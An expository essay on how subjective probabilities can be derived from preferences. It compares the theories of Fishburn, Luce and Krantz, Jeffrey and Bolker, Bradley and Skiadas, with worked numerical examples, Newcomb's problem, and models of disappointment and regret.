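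One more match gives the exact probability. From rankings within events alone, the observer can identify the act that lies halfway between the museum and the hike in the rain. Ruth finds this act in the rain exactly as good as the museum on a dry day. The step from the halfway act up to the museum in the rain is therefore worth as much to her as the step from the museum up to the hike on a dry day. In the weighted numbers V, the step in the rain is 2 − 1 = 1 and the step on a dry day is 6 − 3 = 3. Steps of equal worth can differ in V only if the events have different probabilities, so dry weather must be three times as likely as rain.

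In general, suppose (x, F) is as good as (y, G), (x′, F) is as good as (y′, G), and x is better than x′ on F. Then

p(F)/p(G) = [V(x, F) − V(x′, F)] / [V(y, G) − V(y′, G)].

The separate zeros of V cancel in each difference, and its unit cancels in the ratio. Two matches between a pair of events therefore fix the odds between them, while a single match would only align the zeros. A chain of such pairs fixes the probability of every state.

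This establishes that the probability is unique if the averaging formula holds. Coherence does not guarantee that it holds, even if each act's overall rank lies between its ranks on the separate events. Suppose that when an act has level a in the rain and level b on a dry day, an agent gives it the overall level t that solves t + t² = a + b². She is coherent, since t rises with both a and b, and t always lies between them. But an act with the museum's levels, 8 and 4, has an overall level of about 4.42, and an act with the hike's levels, 0 and 8, has an overall level of about 7.52. The averaging formula would require a probability of rain of 0.11 for the first act and 0.06 for the second.

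Relabelling the levels cannot remove the disagreement, because steps that are equal in the rain are not equal on a dry day. For this agent, the halfway point between levels 0 and 8 is 4 in the rain but the square root of 32, or about 5.7, on a dry day. A theorem that establishes the averaging formula has to exclude such agents.

### An act that breaks the formula

The museum and the hike imply the same probability of rain, but Ruth's preferences could have been such that they did not. Suppose she considers a third act, a matinee at the cinema, which is worth 6 to her in the rain and 2 on a dry day. If the probability of rain is 0.25, the matinee should be worth 3 overall, which is less than the 4 that the museum is worth on a dry day. If Ruth instead finds the matinee as good as the museum on a dry day, the matinee implies a probability of 0.5, which conflicts with the other two acts.

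| Act | Payoff in rain | Payoff when dry | Payoff overall | Implied probability of rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum | 8 | 4 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Hike | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Matinee | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |

No single probability can then describe her. Acts that are equally good on both events provide another test, since an act worth 5 in the rain and 5 on a dry day has to be worth 5 overall. These acts can't be used to calculate the probability, because the fraction becomes 0/0.

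An agent can fail the test without making a mistake. If the student deciding whether to study for an exam does study, her payoffs are 9 from passing and −1 from failing, and her average is 7, which gives a probability of passing of (7 + 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. If she does not study, her payoffs are 10 and 0 and her average is 2, which gives 0.2. Both answers are correct, and they differ because studying changes her chances. The averaging formula with common weights therefore applies only to events that the agent's choice does not influence. In 1974, Michael Balch and Peter Fishburn outlined a theory in which every act has its own probabilities.

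Other failures come from the agent's attitude to risk. She might always give three quarters of the weight to whichever event has the lower payoff. If the museum gives her 8 in the rain and 4 on a dry day, she values it at 5 and appears to give rain a probability of 0.25. If the hike gives her 0 in the rain and 8 on a dry day, she values it at 2 and appears to give rain a probability of 0.75. An observer who asked only about the museum would have no reason to suspect that her weights depend on the payoffs.

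### Coin tosses in place of a rich set of acts

The calculation used a halfway act, and to find such acts the observer needs a rich set of acts and a long series of comparisons. Fishburn had avoided this in *A Mixture-Set Axiomatization of Conditional Subjective Expected Utility* (1973). In his theorem the agent ranks act-event pairs, and the acts include lotteries with known chances over other acts. For example, Ruth could toss a fair coin on Friday and go to the museum if it lands heads or for a hike if it lands tails. If such coin tosses count as acts, there is always an act halfway between any two others.

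In *Subjective Expected Utility*, his survey of the field up to 1980, Fishburn describes an act-event pair as "whatever might happen if you do f and A obtains" and admits that the description is deliberately vague. The agent must rank all the pairs transitively and must not be indifferent between all of them. The theory relies mainly on four further axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
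| Matching mixtures | If (x, F) is as good as (x′, G), and (y, F) is as good as (y′, G), then a fair coin toss between x and y on F is as good as one between x′ and y′ on G |
| Continuity | If one pair ranks strictly above another, it still does after a small enough change in the chances of a lottery |
| Betweenness | If x is at least as good on F as on a disjoint event G, then x on "F or G" ranks no higher than x on F and no lower than x on G |
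| No dominated event | For any disjoint F and G, some act is better on F than on G, and some act is better on G than on F |

If F and G are the same event, the axiom on mixtures gives ordinary expected utility for lotteries, so the coin toss between the museum and the hike is worth the average of 8 and 0 in the rain. If F and G are different events, the axiom requires equal steps on one event to match equal steps on the other, which rules out the agent with the squares.

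Another lottery shows why the weights have to be the same for every act. Ruth could roll a die, go to the museum on a 1, 2, 3 or 4, and hike on a 5 or 6. In the rain this is worth two thirds of 8 plus a third of 0, or 5⅓. On a dry day it is worth two thirds of 4 plus a third of 8, which is also 5⅓. By betweenness the lottery must be worth 5⅓ overall. But its overall payoff is also two thirds of the museum's plus a third of the hike's. If the museum is worth 5 overall, the hike must therefore be worth 6, and both payoffs imply a 0.25 probability of rain. We can balance any act that is better in the rain against any act that is better on a dry day in the same way, and the axiom on dominated events guarantees that there are acts of both kinds.

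The matinee also fails this test. Mixing it with the hike in the same proportions gives a lottery worth 4 in the rain and 4 on a dry day. But if Ruth values the matinee at 4 overall and the hike at 6, she values the lottery at 4⅔ overall, which is more than it is worth to her in either kind of weather.

These axioms give unique weights, but the weights may not form a probability. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, give an example using averages. Suppose we multiply their numbers by 16 and treat them as payoffs for flying a kite in Ruth's weather. Flying the kite is worth 0 in the rain, 8 in calm dry weather and 16 in the wind. Its payoff is 4 on "rain or calm", 12 on "calm or wind", 6 on "rain or wind" and 7 overall. All these numbers respect betweenness. The payoffs of 4 and 12 imply that rain, calm and wind are equally likely,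 but the payoff of 6 implies that rain is five thirds as likely as wind. The overall payoff of 7 gives rain a weight of 5/12 against the other two events together. In the same way, calm gets 1/2 and wind gets 1/4, so the three weights add up to 7/6 instead of 1.

The contradiction would not show up if every other act's payoffs followed the kite's pattern, with only the zero, the unit or the direction changed. It does show up with an act that is worth 10 in the rain, 10 in calm weather and 0 in the wind. This act is worth 7.5 overall if we first average over rain and calm and then bring in wind, but about 7.1 if we first average over calm and wind and then bring in rain. Fishburn therefore adds an axiom that requires acts of this kind. Whenever some act is equally good on two of three disjoint events, there must be an act for which exactly two of the three are equally good. His weights are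 then ordinary conditional probabilities, and with some further conditions the averages extend to infinitely many states.

Lotteries thus replace the rich set of acts that conjoint measurement needs, and no act has to be equally good in every state, but the agent must already understand and accept a scale of known chances. Fishburn reports that David Krantz and his co-authors objected in 1971 that theories of this kind assume such probabilities instead of deriving them from preferences. One can partly meet the objection by including the coin or the die among the uncertain events and checking that the agent treats its sides as equally likely. The objection has some force against a theory of what "probability" means, but much less against using a coin to measure Ruth's belief about rain.

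Fishburn concedes that the axiom on dominated events will sometimes fail in realistic cases. It fails for Mr. Smith if he would rather have his wife alive and no money than any sum of money after her death. Every outcome in which she lives is then better for him than every outcome in which she dies, so the observer cannot find a match between the two events.

In his comments on Fishburn's work, in a volume he edited with McFadden and Wu (1974), Balch proposed a variant in which the prizes of lotteries are act-event pairs. For example, a lottery might yield the museum in the rain with chance 0.25 and the museum on a dry day with chance 0.75. If Ruth finds her actual prospect at the museum as good as this lottery, her probability of rain is 0.25. Mr. Smith could likewise compare the real operation with a lottery in which his wife lives with a known chance. This method gives the probability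 in one step, but it uses the mixtures of different events that Fishburn had wanted to avoid. No one could actually run Ruth's lottery, because a coin can decide whether she goes to the museum but not whether it rains.

### Events as members of a group

Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi obtain a probability from a theorem about groups. Suppose every person and every group in a society ranks lotteries by expected utility. A condition called extended Pareto requires that if two groups with no members in common both rank one lottery at least as high as another, their union does too, and that the union ranks the first lottery strictly higher if either group does. This condition is coherence with people in place of states and groups in place of events. Under two further assumptions, each group's utility is a weighted average of its members' utilities, and the members keep the same relative weights in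 every group.

When the theorem is applied to a single agent, the weights of people become the probabilities of states. The agent's options are "conditional constant acts", which yield the same lottery in every state of an event and are undefined outside it. For each event, she ranks these lotteries by expected utility. This theory again takes consequences as given, since the lotteries' prizes are outcomes from a fixed list, but the value of an outcome can vary with the state.

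The proof takes two lotteries, one of which the agent prefers to the other in every state, and scales the utility on each event so that they differ by 1. Under Extended Pareto, the expected-utility ranking on "F or G" agrees with the rankings on F and on G whenever those two agree, so its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs, with positive weights. Because the two lotteries differ by 1 on all three scales, the weights add up to 1 and the sum is a weighted average. A richness condition excludes patterns like the kite's. It requires three states such that, for each one, there are two lotteries where the agent strictly prefers the first in that state but finds the second at least as good in the other two.

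The probability is still not unique. Setting the difference between the reference lotteries to 1 in every state is a convention, like Savage's convention about constant acts, and it leaves the same trade-off between probability and utility.

Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi remove this freedom by requiring the agent to find each of the two reference lotteries equally good in every state. For example, Ruth might find a concert as good in the rain as on a dry day, and a dental check-up equally unpleasant in both. These are two matches between events, as before, but each now uses the same lottery on both sides. The convention becomes a judgement that Ruth can accept or reject. Edi Karni and the economist David Schmeidler had used a similar condition in 2007, but their two lotteries had to be the best and the worst of all. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi allow any two lotteries that meet their requirement,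 provided Ruth prefers the same one in every state.

The theorem requires Ruth to be indifferent between the concert supposing that it rains and the concert supposing that it is dry. No bet offers her that comparison, although the notation for a conditional constant act looks like a bet that gives her the concert if it rains and leaves her out if it doesn't. If she had to choose between that bet and one that gives her the concert only if it is dry, she would choose the second, because she thinks dry weather is three times as likely as rain. Her choice would depend on both her beliefs and her tastes, which is the problem that defeated the observer of Mr. Smith.

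### Rankings that nobody can act on

The main objection to all of these theorems is that Ruth can choose between the museum and the hike but not whether it rains. If preferences are only dispositions to choose, then "the museum in the rain is better than the museum on a dry day" does not report a preference, and the probability that depends on it is no better grounded than Savage's convention. Fishburn acknowledges that comparing pairs on different events may raise conceptual difficulties but presumes that the agent can do it. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi describe their conditional preferences as hypothetical.

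They also mention a reading that would make rankings within an event observable, in which the agent's preference given rain is the one she has after learning that it will rain. An observer could then watch what Ruth chooses after a reliable forecast. This does not help with comparisons between events, because Ruth can never learn both that it will rain and that it will be dry. It would also replace the original preference with a different one in cases like the patient's medical test, which loses its appeal once she knows she is healthy.

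A better reply is that choices are only one source of evidence about preferences, and that Ruth can find out by introspection how the pairs compare and tell the observer. If she has already bought a museum ticket, she knows whether she is hoping for rain. Comparing the museum in the rain with the hike on a dry day is harder, but she only has to imagine two possible Saturdays. Savage's theory also requires rankings that nobody can act on, and some of those rankings involve impossible acts, whereas every pair Ruth has to rank could actually happen to her.

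This defends the meaning of the rankings better than their accuracy. Ruth has nothing at stake when she answers, and small errors in her answers noticeably change the calculated probability. If she rates the museum on a dry day at 4.5 instead of 4, the probability of rain calculated from the museum is 0.14, and if she rates it at 3.5, the probability is 0.33. Asking about more acts helps because they should all give the same probability, and answers that agree across many acts are unlikely to be guesses.

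An observer who trusts introspection could also ask Ruth how likely she thinks rain is, and often that would be sensible. But the comparisons can be used to check her answer. If she said 0.6, her payoffs would make the museum worth 6.4 and the hike 3.2, which would conflict with her preference for the hike.

Economists who distrust stated preferences have looked for choices that provide the same information, such as those made by people who can influence which event occurs. Others have changed what the agent ranks. Luce and Krantz treat an act tied to an event as an option someone might actually take, while the philosopher Richard Jeffrey has the agent rank propositions by how much she would like to learn that they are true.

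## Conditional decisions and propositions: Luce and Krantz, Jeffrey and Bolker

Luce and Krantz were dissatisfied with Savage's assumption that acts never influence which events occur, so their 1971 theory gives each act only the states that matter to it. Fishburn illustrates the idea with a traveller going from New York to Boston by plane or bus. What happens to her depends on things like airport delays if she flies, and on traffic if she takes the bus. In Savage's theory, each state has to specify how both trips would go, although a traveller who flies may never find out how the bus ride would have gone. With ten possibilities for each trip, Savage's theory needs 100 states, while Luce and Krantz's needs only 20.

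### Joining decisions on different events

A conditional decision assigns a consequence to every state in one event and to no other state. Flying with a particular airline is a decision f on the event A, which contains the ten air states. Taking a particular bus line is a decision g on the event B, which contains the ten bus states. Because A and B have no state in common, one can join f and g into a single decision f + g on "A or B", which has the consequences of f in the air states and those of g in the bus states. The theorem gives the joined decision the value

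U(f + g) = P(A | A or B)U(f) + P(B | A or B)U(g),

where P(A | A or B) is the probability of A given that A or B holds. This is the averaging formula again, except that the two parts can now come from different acts.

The approach can handle the student whose chance of passing an exam rises from 0.2 to 0.8 if she studies. Studying and not studying are separate events, each with one state for passing and one for failing, so there is no shared event "she passes" on which not studying looks better. But all decisions on the same event must share its probabilities, so two methods of studying with different chances of success would need separate events.

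The axioms assume a single transitive ranking of all conditional decisions, including those on different events. The decisions must include every join of two decisions on disjoint events and every restriction of a decision to a smaller non-null event. If decisions f and g on disjoint events are equally good, their join f + g is as good as either of them. If f is better than another decision on the same event, replacing that decision with f improves any join that contains it.

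This lets an observer compare the steps between decisions on A by finding which changes on B offset them, as in conjoint measurement. A further axiom requires such comparisons to agree between events. If one step on A is at least as large as another, and each decision at the ends of those steps is matched by an equally good decision on B, then the first step on B must also be at least as large as the second. An Archimedean axiom rules out infinitely large steps, and there must be at least three disjoint non-null events.

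The most demanding axiom requires that for every decision and every non-null event, some decision on that event be equally good. Mr. Smith may violate it, as he may violate Fishburn's axiom on dominated events. Luce and Krantz acknowledged that their structural conditions are strong but showed that Savage's are stronger. Given all the axioms, the probability is unique and U is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

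The theory includes consequences from the start, because a decision assigns them to states, but so far only whole decisions have utilities. Two more axioms extend utility to consequences. The first requires every consequence to be the constant result of a decision on at least one event. The second requires the agent to be indifferent between decisions on different events that have the same constant consequence, so a consequence is equally good wherever it occurs. The rest of the theorem holds without these two axioms, so they can be dropped to let payoffs vary with the state.

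### What the joining probability measures

P(A) has no obvious meaning for the traveller. It can't be the probability that she will fly. If she is choosing between one flight and one bus ride and prefers the flight, she will certainly fly, but the theory needs a P(A) between 0 and 1 that is the same for every airline and every bus line. Balch made this objection in 1974. P(A) also can't be the probability that one of the air states obtains. The airport will be in some condition whatever she does, so that probability is 1, as is the probability that one of the road states obtains.

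Luce and Krantz answered that an outside event, such as a biased coin landing heads, determines the choice between the two. On this reading, f + g means that the traveller flies if the coin lands heads and takes the bus otherwise, and P(A) is her subjective probability of heads. The coin does not appear in the axioms. It is also irrelevant to questions about a single means of travel, so the probability of bad weather given the air states is just her probability of bad weather.

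It does not drop out when a decision joins flying in bad weather to taking the bus in good weather. Suppose she gives bad weather a probability of 0.25. If heads has probability 0.5, the weight on flying is

(0.25 × 0.5)/(0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.25.

If heads has probability 0.8, the weight is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.15), or about 0.57, although her opinion of the weather is the same. To rank this decision, she has to imagine that a coin toss determines her transport and that the weather is bad if she takes the plane but good if she takes the bus. Armendt (1986), in *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory*, objects to decisions that join parts conditional on different events and finds them in general "highly unintuitive". The coin gives P(A) a clear meaning, but the theorem still relies on rankings of decisions like this one.

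### Spohn's argument against probabilities for acts

Wolfgang Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, argues that a decision model should not assign probabilities to the agent's own acts. An agent chooses the act she likes best, however likely she was to choose it. Such probabilities therefore would not help to explain her choices or her preferences, and an observer could not discover them from either.

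His second argument concerns betting. The odds at which someone will bet on an event usually indicate how likely she thinks it is. But if Ruth bets that she will go hiking, she can make sure she wins. She will take the bet and go hiking if the winnings make hiking her best option, and otherwise she will decline. The size of her stake makes no difference, so we cannot infer a probability from the odds.

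People do say things like "I'm very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter". According to Spohn, they mean that they are unlikely to be in a situation where wearing shorts would be best, such as an unusually warm winter or an offer of 1,000 marks to do it. The remark is out of place once they have to decide whether to wear shorts.

The principle also rules out unconditional probabilities for events that depend on the act. An unconditional probability of 0.5 that the student passes, for example, would imply that her probability of studying is (0.5 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.5.

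Spohn finds the same problem in Luce and Krantz's theory. If a decision to fly is compatible only with the states in A, then A amounts to the proposition that the traveller flies, and P(A) is a hidden probability for her own act. This objection doesn't apply in the coin example, where P(A) concerns the coin. But Spohn prefers a different reading, on which only decisions defined on all the states are acts. A decision defined on a smaller event is then one of these acts, considered on the hypothesis that the agent has learned that the event obtains. This reading makes sense of the rankings, but it again requires the states to be independent of the acts. The theory therefore represents beliefs no more generally than Savage's, and the student's case is again a problem for it.

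Spohn thinks the theory's real advance is in how it treats utility. He leaves out the two axioms about constant results and proves that, under a fairly weak structural condition, the value of a decision on A is the average over A of a function V(s, c) of both the state s and the consequence c. The condition always holds if there are countably many states. Mr. Smith can thus value $50 differently depending on whether his wife lives, and V need not be defined for combinations of state and consequence that no decision could produce. V(s, c) is the subjective payoff in state s of any act that has consequence c there. Two acts with the same consequence in a state must therefore have the same payoff there, which Skiadas does not require.

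### Ranking propositions

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave up the distinction between acts, events and consequences in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and Ethan Bolker, a mathematician, provided axioms for the theory in 1967. For Jeffrey, all three are propositions, and an act is a proposition that the agent thinks she can make true. She ranks A above B if she would rather learn that A is true than that B is true. Every proposition of non-zero probability has a desirability, which is an average over the ways it can be true. If A and B cannot both be true, then

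U(A or B) = P(A | A or B)U(A) + P(B | A or B)U(B).

For example, the proposition that Ruth goes to the museum can be true with or without rain, and its desirability is the museum's average payoff of 5. Each payoff is weighted by its probability given the act, so the student's two options are worth 7 and 2 without any special choice of states. The theory needs no constant acts and doesn't require anyone to rank impossible combinations of acts and states.

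Events also have desirabilities in this theory. Suppose Ruth thinks she is equally likely to visit the museum or go hiking, whatever the weather. Rain is then worth 4 to her, the average of 8 and 0, and dry weather is worth 6, the average of 4 and 8, so she hopes it stays dry. If she were sure she would go to the museum, she would hope for rain.

In Bolker's theory, the agent ranks all propositions except contradictions, and her ranking is transitive and continuous. Under the averaging axiom, if A and B exclude each other, "A or B" ranks strictly between them when one is better, and is as good as either when they are equally good. The impartiality axiom provides a test of equal probability. Suppose that A, B and C exclude one another, A and B are worth 8 and C is worth 0. The value of "A or C" is then 8 times A's share of the combined probability of A and C, so "A or C" and "B or C" are equally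 good only if A and B are equally likely. The axiom requires that if A and B pass this test with one such C, "A or D" and "B or D" are equally good for every D that excludes both A and B. Bolker also assumes that every proposition divides into more specific ones, so no proposition describes the world completely.

This theory assigns probabilities to acts, which violates Spohn's principle. Fishburn raises a related problem with the averaging axiom. Suppose a hike is worth 6 to Ruth and a museum visit 5. If she learns that she will do one or the other, she can choose the hike, so the news should be worth 6. But the axiom requires a value strictly between 5 and 6, as if there were some chance that she would choose the museum. Fishburn does not object to this in itself, although he thinks it strongly suggests probabilistic choice. The requirement is plausible if Ruth is wondering on Monday what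 she will feel like doing on Saturday, but not if she is deciding now. Removing the probabilities of acts would be a major change to the theory because, as Spohn points out, "museum or hike" would then have no expected utility.

### Many probabilities for one ranking

Jeffrey and Bolker's theorem determines the numbers less precisely than the theorems of Savage, Fishburn, or Luce and Krantz. The table gives two descriptions of Ruth.

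| Proposition | Probability, first description | Desirability, first description | Probability, second description | Desirability, second description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum and rain | 1/8 | 8 | 1/6 | 8 |
| Museum and dry | 3/8 | 4 | 3/10 | 6⅔ |
| Hike and rain | 1/8 | 0 | 1/30 | 0 |
| Hike and dry | 3/8 | 8 | 1/2 | 8 |

In the second description the museum is worth about 7.14 and the hike 7.5, so the hike still ranks higher. Rain and a dry day at the museum are both worth 6⅔ in this description, and both are worth 4 in the first. Every proposition one can build from these four has the same rank in both descriptions.

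The reason is that P(A)U(A), the product of a proposition's probability and its desirability, adds up over propositions that exclude each other, just as probability does. Any fixed combination of the two quantities also adds up. One can therefore choose four numbers a, b, c and d and define

P′(A) = P(A)(cU(A) + d) and U′(A) = (aU(A) + b)/(cU(A) + d).

The new desirabilities are averages weighted by the new probabilities. The expression cU(A) + d must be positive for every proposition and equal to 1 for the proposition certain to be true, so that the total probability remains 1. The order stays the same if ad is greater than bc. Ruth's second description has a = 4/3, b = 0, c = 2/15 and d = 4/15.

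A positive c shifts probability towards propositions the agent would like to be true, and the new desirabilities compensate for the shift. If desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, c must be 0, because otherwise cU(A) + d would be negative for some proposition. If they are limited, as Ruth's are, the agent's ranking of propositions alone cannot determine her probabilities.

### How fixed event probabilities make c zero

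In the second description, the probability of rain is about 0.36 given that Ruth goes to the museum and about 0.06 given that she hikes. If we require each event to have the same probability given every act, we exclude this description and every other one with c different from 0. U(x, F) denotes the desirability of "act x and event F", U(x) that of x alone, and p(F) the fixed probability of F in the original description.

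1. In a rival description, the probability of F given x is P′(x and F)/P′(x).
2. Substituting the formula for P′ turns this into p(F) times the fraction (cU(x, F) + d)/(cU(x) + d).
3. If the rival also gives F the same probability for every act, the fraction has to be the same for every act.
4. For rain, the fraction is (8c + d)/(5c + d) for the museum and d/(6c + d) for the hike, and all four of these expressions are positive. If c is above 0, the first fraction is greater than 1 and the second less than 1. If c is below 0, it is the other way round. The fractions can be equal only if c is 0.
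5. When c is 0, d has to be 1. The rival probabilities are then the original ones, and U′ = aU + b.

Two acts are enough here because one is better in the rain than overall and the other is worse. Two may not be enough for Mr. Smith, whose acts might all be better if his wife lives. Suppose he gives her an even chance of living. One bet is worth 10 to him if she lives and 2 if she dies, and another is worth 12 and 3. A rival description multiplies each probability by U + 6 and then rescales the results to sum to one. This changes the even odds to 16 to 8 for the first bet and 18 to 9 for the second. Both are two to one, so the rival passes the test. A third bet, worth 11 and 2, rules out the rival because its odds become 17 to 8.

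In general, three acts suffice if their pairs of payoffs do not lie on a straight line. The probability can therefore be unique even if every act is better on one event than on the other, a case that Fishburn's axioms exclude.

Both descriptions of Ruth fit her ranking equally well, so the ranking does not reveal whether the requirement holds. An observer has to know, or assume, that Ruth does not treat her plans as evidence about the weather. This assumption concerns her beliefs, whereas Savage's convention about constant acts concerned her tastes. It is usually safe for the weather, and an observer who doubts it can ask her.

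### When an act is evidence

Jeffrey's formula is less safe when an agent's choice is a symptom of something she cannot change. Armendt discusses a smoker who believes that a gene disposes people both to smoke and to develop cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. Enjoying a cigarette is worth 2 to him and cancer −1,000. His probability of cancer is 0.74 given that he smokes and 0.26 given that he refrains, because smoking is a sign of the gene. The formula gives smoking about −738 and refraining about −260, so refraining ranks higher even though it cannot remove the gene. If cancer had the same probability for both acts, smoking would be worth 1.8 more than refraining.

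The same conflict arises in Newcomb's problem. A player can take a closed box alone or together with a second box containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if he expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if he expected the player to take both. Under Jeffrey's formula, taking one box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $101,000. But the contents of the closed box are already fixed, so taking both always brings $1,000 more than taking the closed box alone.

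Armendt considers Jeffrey's answers wrong and defends causal decision theory, which weights the possible states of the world by probabilities that do not change with the act. To give that theory a foundation, he reinterprets Fishburn's 1973 theorem, changing it only slightly. Jeffrey and his defenders have proposed refinements to avoid these recommendations. The dispute does not affect cases like Ruth's, because the two theories agree when the relevant events have the same probability given every act. But the argument for c = 0 does not apply to the smoker, who thinks his choice is evidence about his genes.

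### Conditional prospects

The philosopher Richard Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, argues that Savage's and Jeffrey's formulas apply to different kinds of option, so their theories are not rivals. He adds conditional prospects such as "if it rains, Ruth goes to the museum" to Jeffrey's propositions. A Savage act is then a conjunction of conditionals that specifies what will happen in each state.

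For example, suppose Ruth considers the perverse plan of going to the museum if it is dry and hiking if it rains. Savage's formula weights the two parts by the probabilities of the weather, so the plan is worth 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 3. Jeffrey's formula applies instead to the proposition "either Ruth goes to the museum and it is dry, or she hikes and it rains", and weights each part by its probability given that the proposition is true. If Ruth gives herself a one in ten chance of going to the museum, whatever the weather, the parts have probabilities 0.075 and 0.225. Given the proposition, these become 0.25 and 0.75, so it is worth 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 0 = 1. Both results are correct, because adopting a plan is different from learning that one of two things has happened.

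Bradley's main axiom for conditionals says that the ranking of "if F, then x" and "if F, then y" must match the ranking of "F and x" and "F and y". Tastes can therefore depend on the state. To measure desirability, he follows the philosopher Frank Ramsey and uses propositions, such as that a coin will land heads, that the agent does not care about in themselves and thinks as likely true as false. He sets the desirability of the certain proposition at zero. When "if heads, then z" ranks equally with "if heads, then x, and if tails, then y", the desirability of z is the sum of those of x and y. Such sums determine the desirability scale except for its unit, and the probability is unique. The weights of "if it rains" and "if it is dry" remain 0.25 and 0.75 whatever comes after them, so the conditionals replace the fixed event probabilities used in the argument for c = 0.

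The theorem needs strong conditions. For any two propositions, there must be something that could happen along with the first and make it exactly as good as the second. Bradley concedes that this condition is demanding, and Mr. Smith may again fail to meet it. Every desirability must also have an equal and opposite one, and any two must have a sum, so nothing can be the best or the worst possible outcome.

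Bradley holds that the degree of belief in "if A, then B" should be the probability of B given A. David Lewis proved that this rule leads to contradictions if conditionals are ordinary propositions with ordinary probabilities. Bradley keeps the rule and gives up the standard logic for conditionals, so his theory, unlike Jeffrey's, does not treat all its objects in the same way.

Bradley also objects to ranking act-event pairs. He thinks that "the museum, relative to rain" and "the hike, relative to dry weather" are not possibilities, and that comparing them would be like comparing how high two hills look from different places. But his objection depends on how one understands the pair. If (museum, rain) means the proposition that Ruth goes to the museum and it rains, she can compare it, from her present standpoint, with the proposition that she hikes and it is dry. Bradley's own theory contains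 both propositions. Jeffrey's framework therefore offers a good interpretation of the cross-event comparisons that Fishburn's theorem requires.

### Utility without complete worlds

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, used Jeffrey and Bolker's theory for another purpose in his 2020 post *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. He accepts that a rational agent maximises expected utility. But he rejects the view that her utility must be a function that computes a number from a complete description of a possible world, so that the value of any less specific proposition is an average over worlds. Jeffrey and Bolker's theory assigns desirabilities directly to propositions and does not require complete worlds.

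Demski considers an agent who cares only that someone eventually presses a certain button. A world is worth 1 if someone presses the button and 0 if nobody ever does. If time has no end, no program that reads a world's history day by day can compute this utility. In a world where nobody ever presses the button, the program would have to keep reading forever, because someone might still press it the next day.

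The agent can still assign sensible desirabilities to propositions. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.8 probability that someone will press the button at some time. If the probability that someone has pressed it by a given date is 0.4, the proposition "nobody has pressed it by then" is worth 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. For later dates at which that probability is 0.7 and 0.79, the proposition is worth about 0.33 and 0.05. She can calculate these values without inspecting an infinite history.

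This shows that an agent does not have to compute utility from worlds, but a utility function on worlds may still exist. The button example has an obvious one, even though no program can compute it. More generally, Fishburn notes that under suitable mathematical conditions one can recover a utility for each complete world from Jeffrey and Bolker's numbers, so that the desirability of a proposition is the average utility of the worlds where it is true. Spohn adds that this function is only almost unique, because changing it on a set of worlds with total probability zero leaves every average the same. If each world has probability zero, the utility of any single world is therefore arbitrary, which supports Demski's view that an agent's values do not have to start from worlds.

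A more serious difficulty is that Bolker's axioms require a complete and consistent ranking of infinitely many propositions. An agent with limited computing power cannot check all the logical relations between them. She could satisfy the axioms only approximately, and the theorem does not bound how far her probabilities and desirabilities could then be from those of an agent who satisfied the axioms exactly.

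## Disappointment, regret and the charge that the theory rules nothing out

Jeffrey lets an agent care about any proposition, and Skiadas gives her much the same freedom in valuing acts. In his theory, an act's payoff in a state can depend on what the same act would have brought in another state (disappointment), what a rejected act would have brought (regret), or when the agent learns the truth (the subjective value of information). Skiadas applied the theory to all three in 1997. But a theory that allows so many motives might fit any choices.

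### Two tickets that pay nothing on tails

Suppose Ruth can choose between two tickets whose payoffs depend on the toss of a fair coin. Ticket A pays $90 on heads and ticket B pays $30. Neither pays anything on tails, but tails is a bigger letdown for someone who holds ticket A.

The idea that a given result is less satisfying when the act as a whole is better can be expressed in Skiadas's framework as a condition on rankings. Suppose acts x and y bring the same amount of money in every state in F. If the agent ranks x at least as high as y overall, she ranks y at least as high as x on F.

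A simple rule meets this condition. Let m(x, s) be the money that act x brings in state s, and let v(x) be the overall value of x. Then

u(x, s) = m(x, s) − β(v(x) − m(x, s)) if m(x, s) is below v(x), and u(x, s) = m(x, s) otherwise,

where β is 0 or more and measures how much the agent minds disappointment. The overall value is the average of these payoffs, so it appears on both sides of an equation. With β = 1, the equation for ticket A is v = 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × (0 − v), which makes v equal to 30.

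| Ticket | Money (heads, tails) | Payoffs (heads, tails) | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 0 | 90, −30 | 30 |
| B | 30, 0 | 30, −10 | 10 |

Ruth prefers ticket A overall but ticket B on tails, where both pay nothing. The rule is a rearranged version of one that the economist Faruk Gul proposed in 1991.

Her payoffs imply the right probability of heads, since (30 + 30)/(90 + 30) and (10 + 10)/(30 + 10) are both one half. An observer who treated the money as her payoffs would calculate 30/90 from ticket A and conclude that she gives heads one chance in three. If he offered her tickets that paid on tails, he would also get one chance in three for tails, so the two probabilities would not add up to 1.

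### Regret and unwelcome news

Regret adds a further complication because it depends on an act other than the one chosen. Suppose a draw has three equally likely results, and three acts have the following payoffs.

| Act | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| b | $20 | $30 | $10 |
| c | $30 | $10 | $20 |

Ruth's payoff is now the money she receives minus any regret that the rejected act would have paid more. Her regret is 3 for missing $10 and 12 for missing $20. If she takes a and rejects b, her payoffs are 7, 17 and 30, which average 18. If she takes b and rejects a, they are 20, 30 and −2, which average 16. So she chooses a over b, and by the same calculation b over c and c over a.

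No single ranking of a, b and c fits these choices, but Skiadas's theory needs a transitive ranking on every event. One can restore transitivity by making the rejected alternative part of the act, so that "a instead of b" and "a instead of c" become separate acts. This gives six acts, three worth 18 and three worth 16, and removes the cycle.

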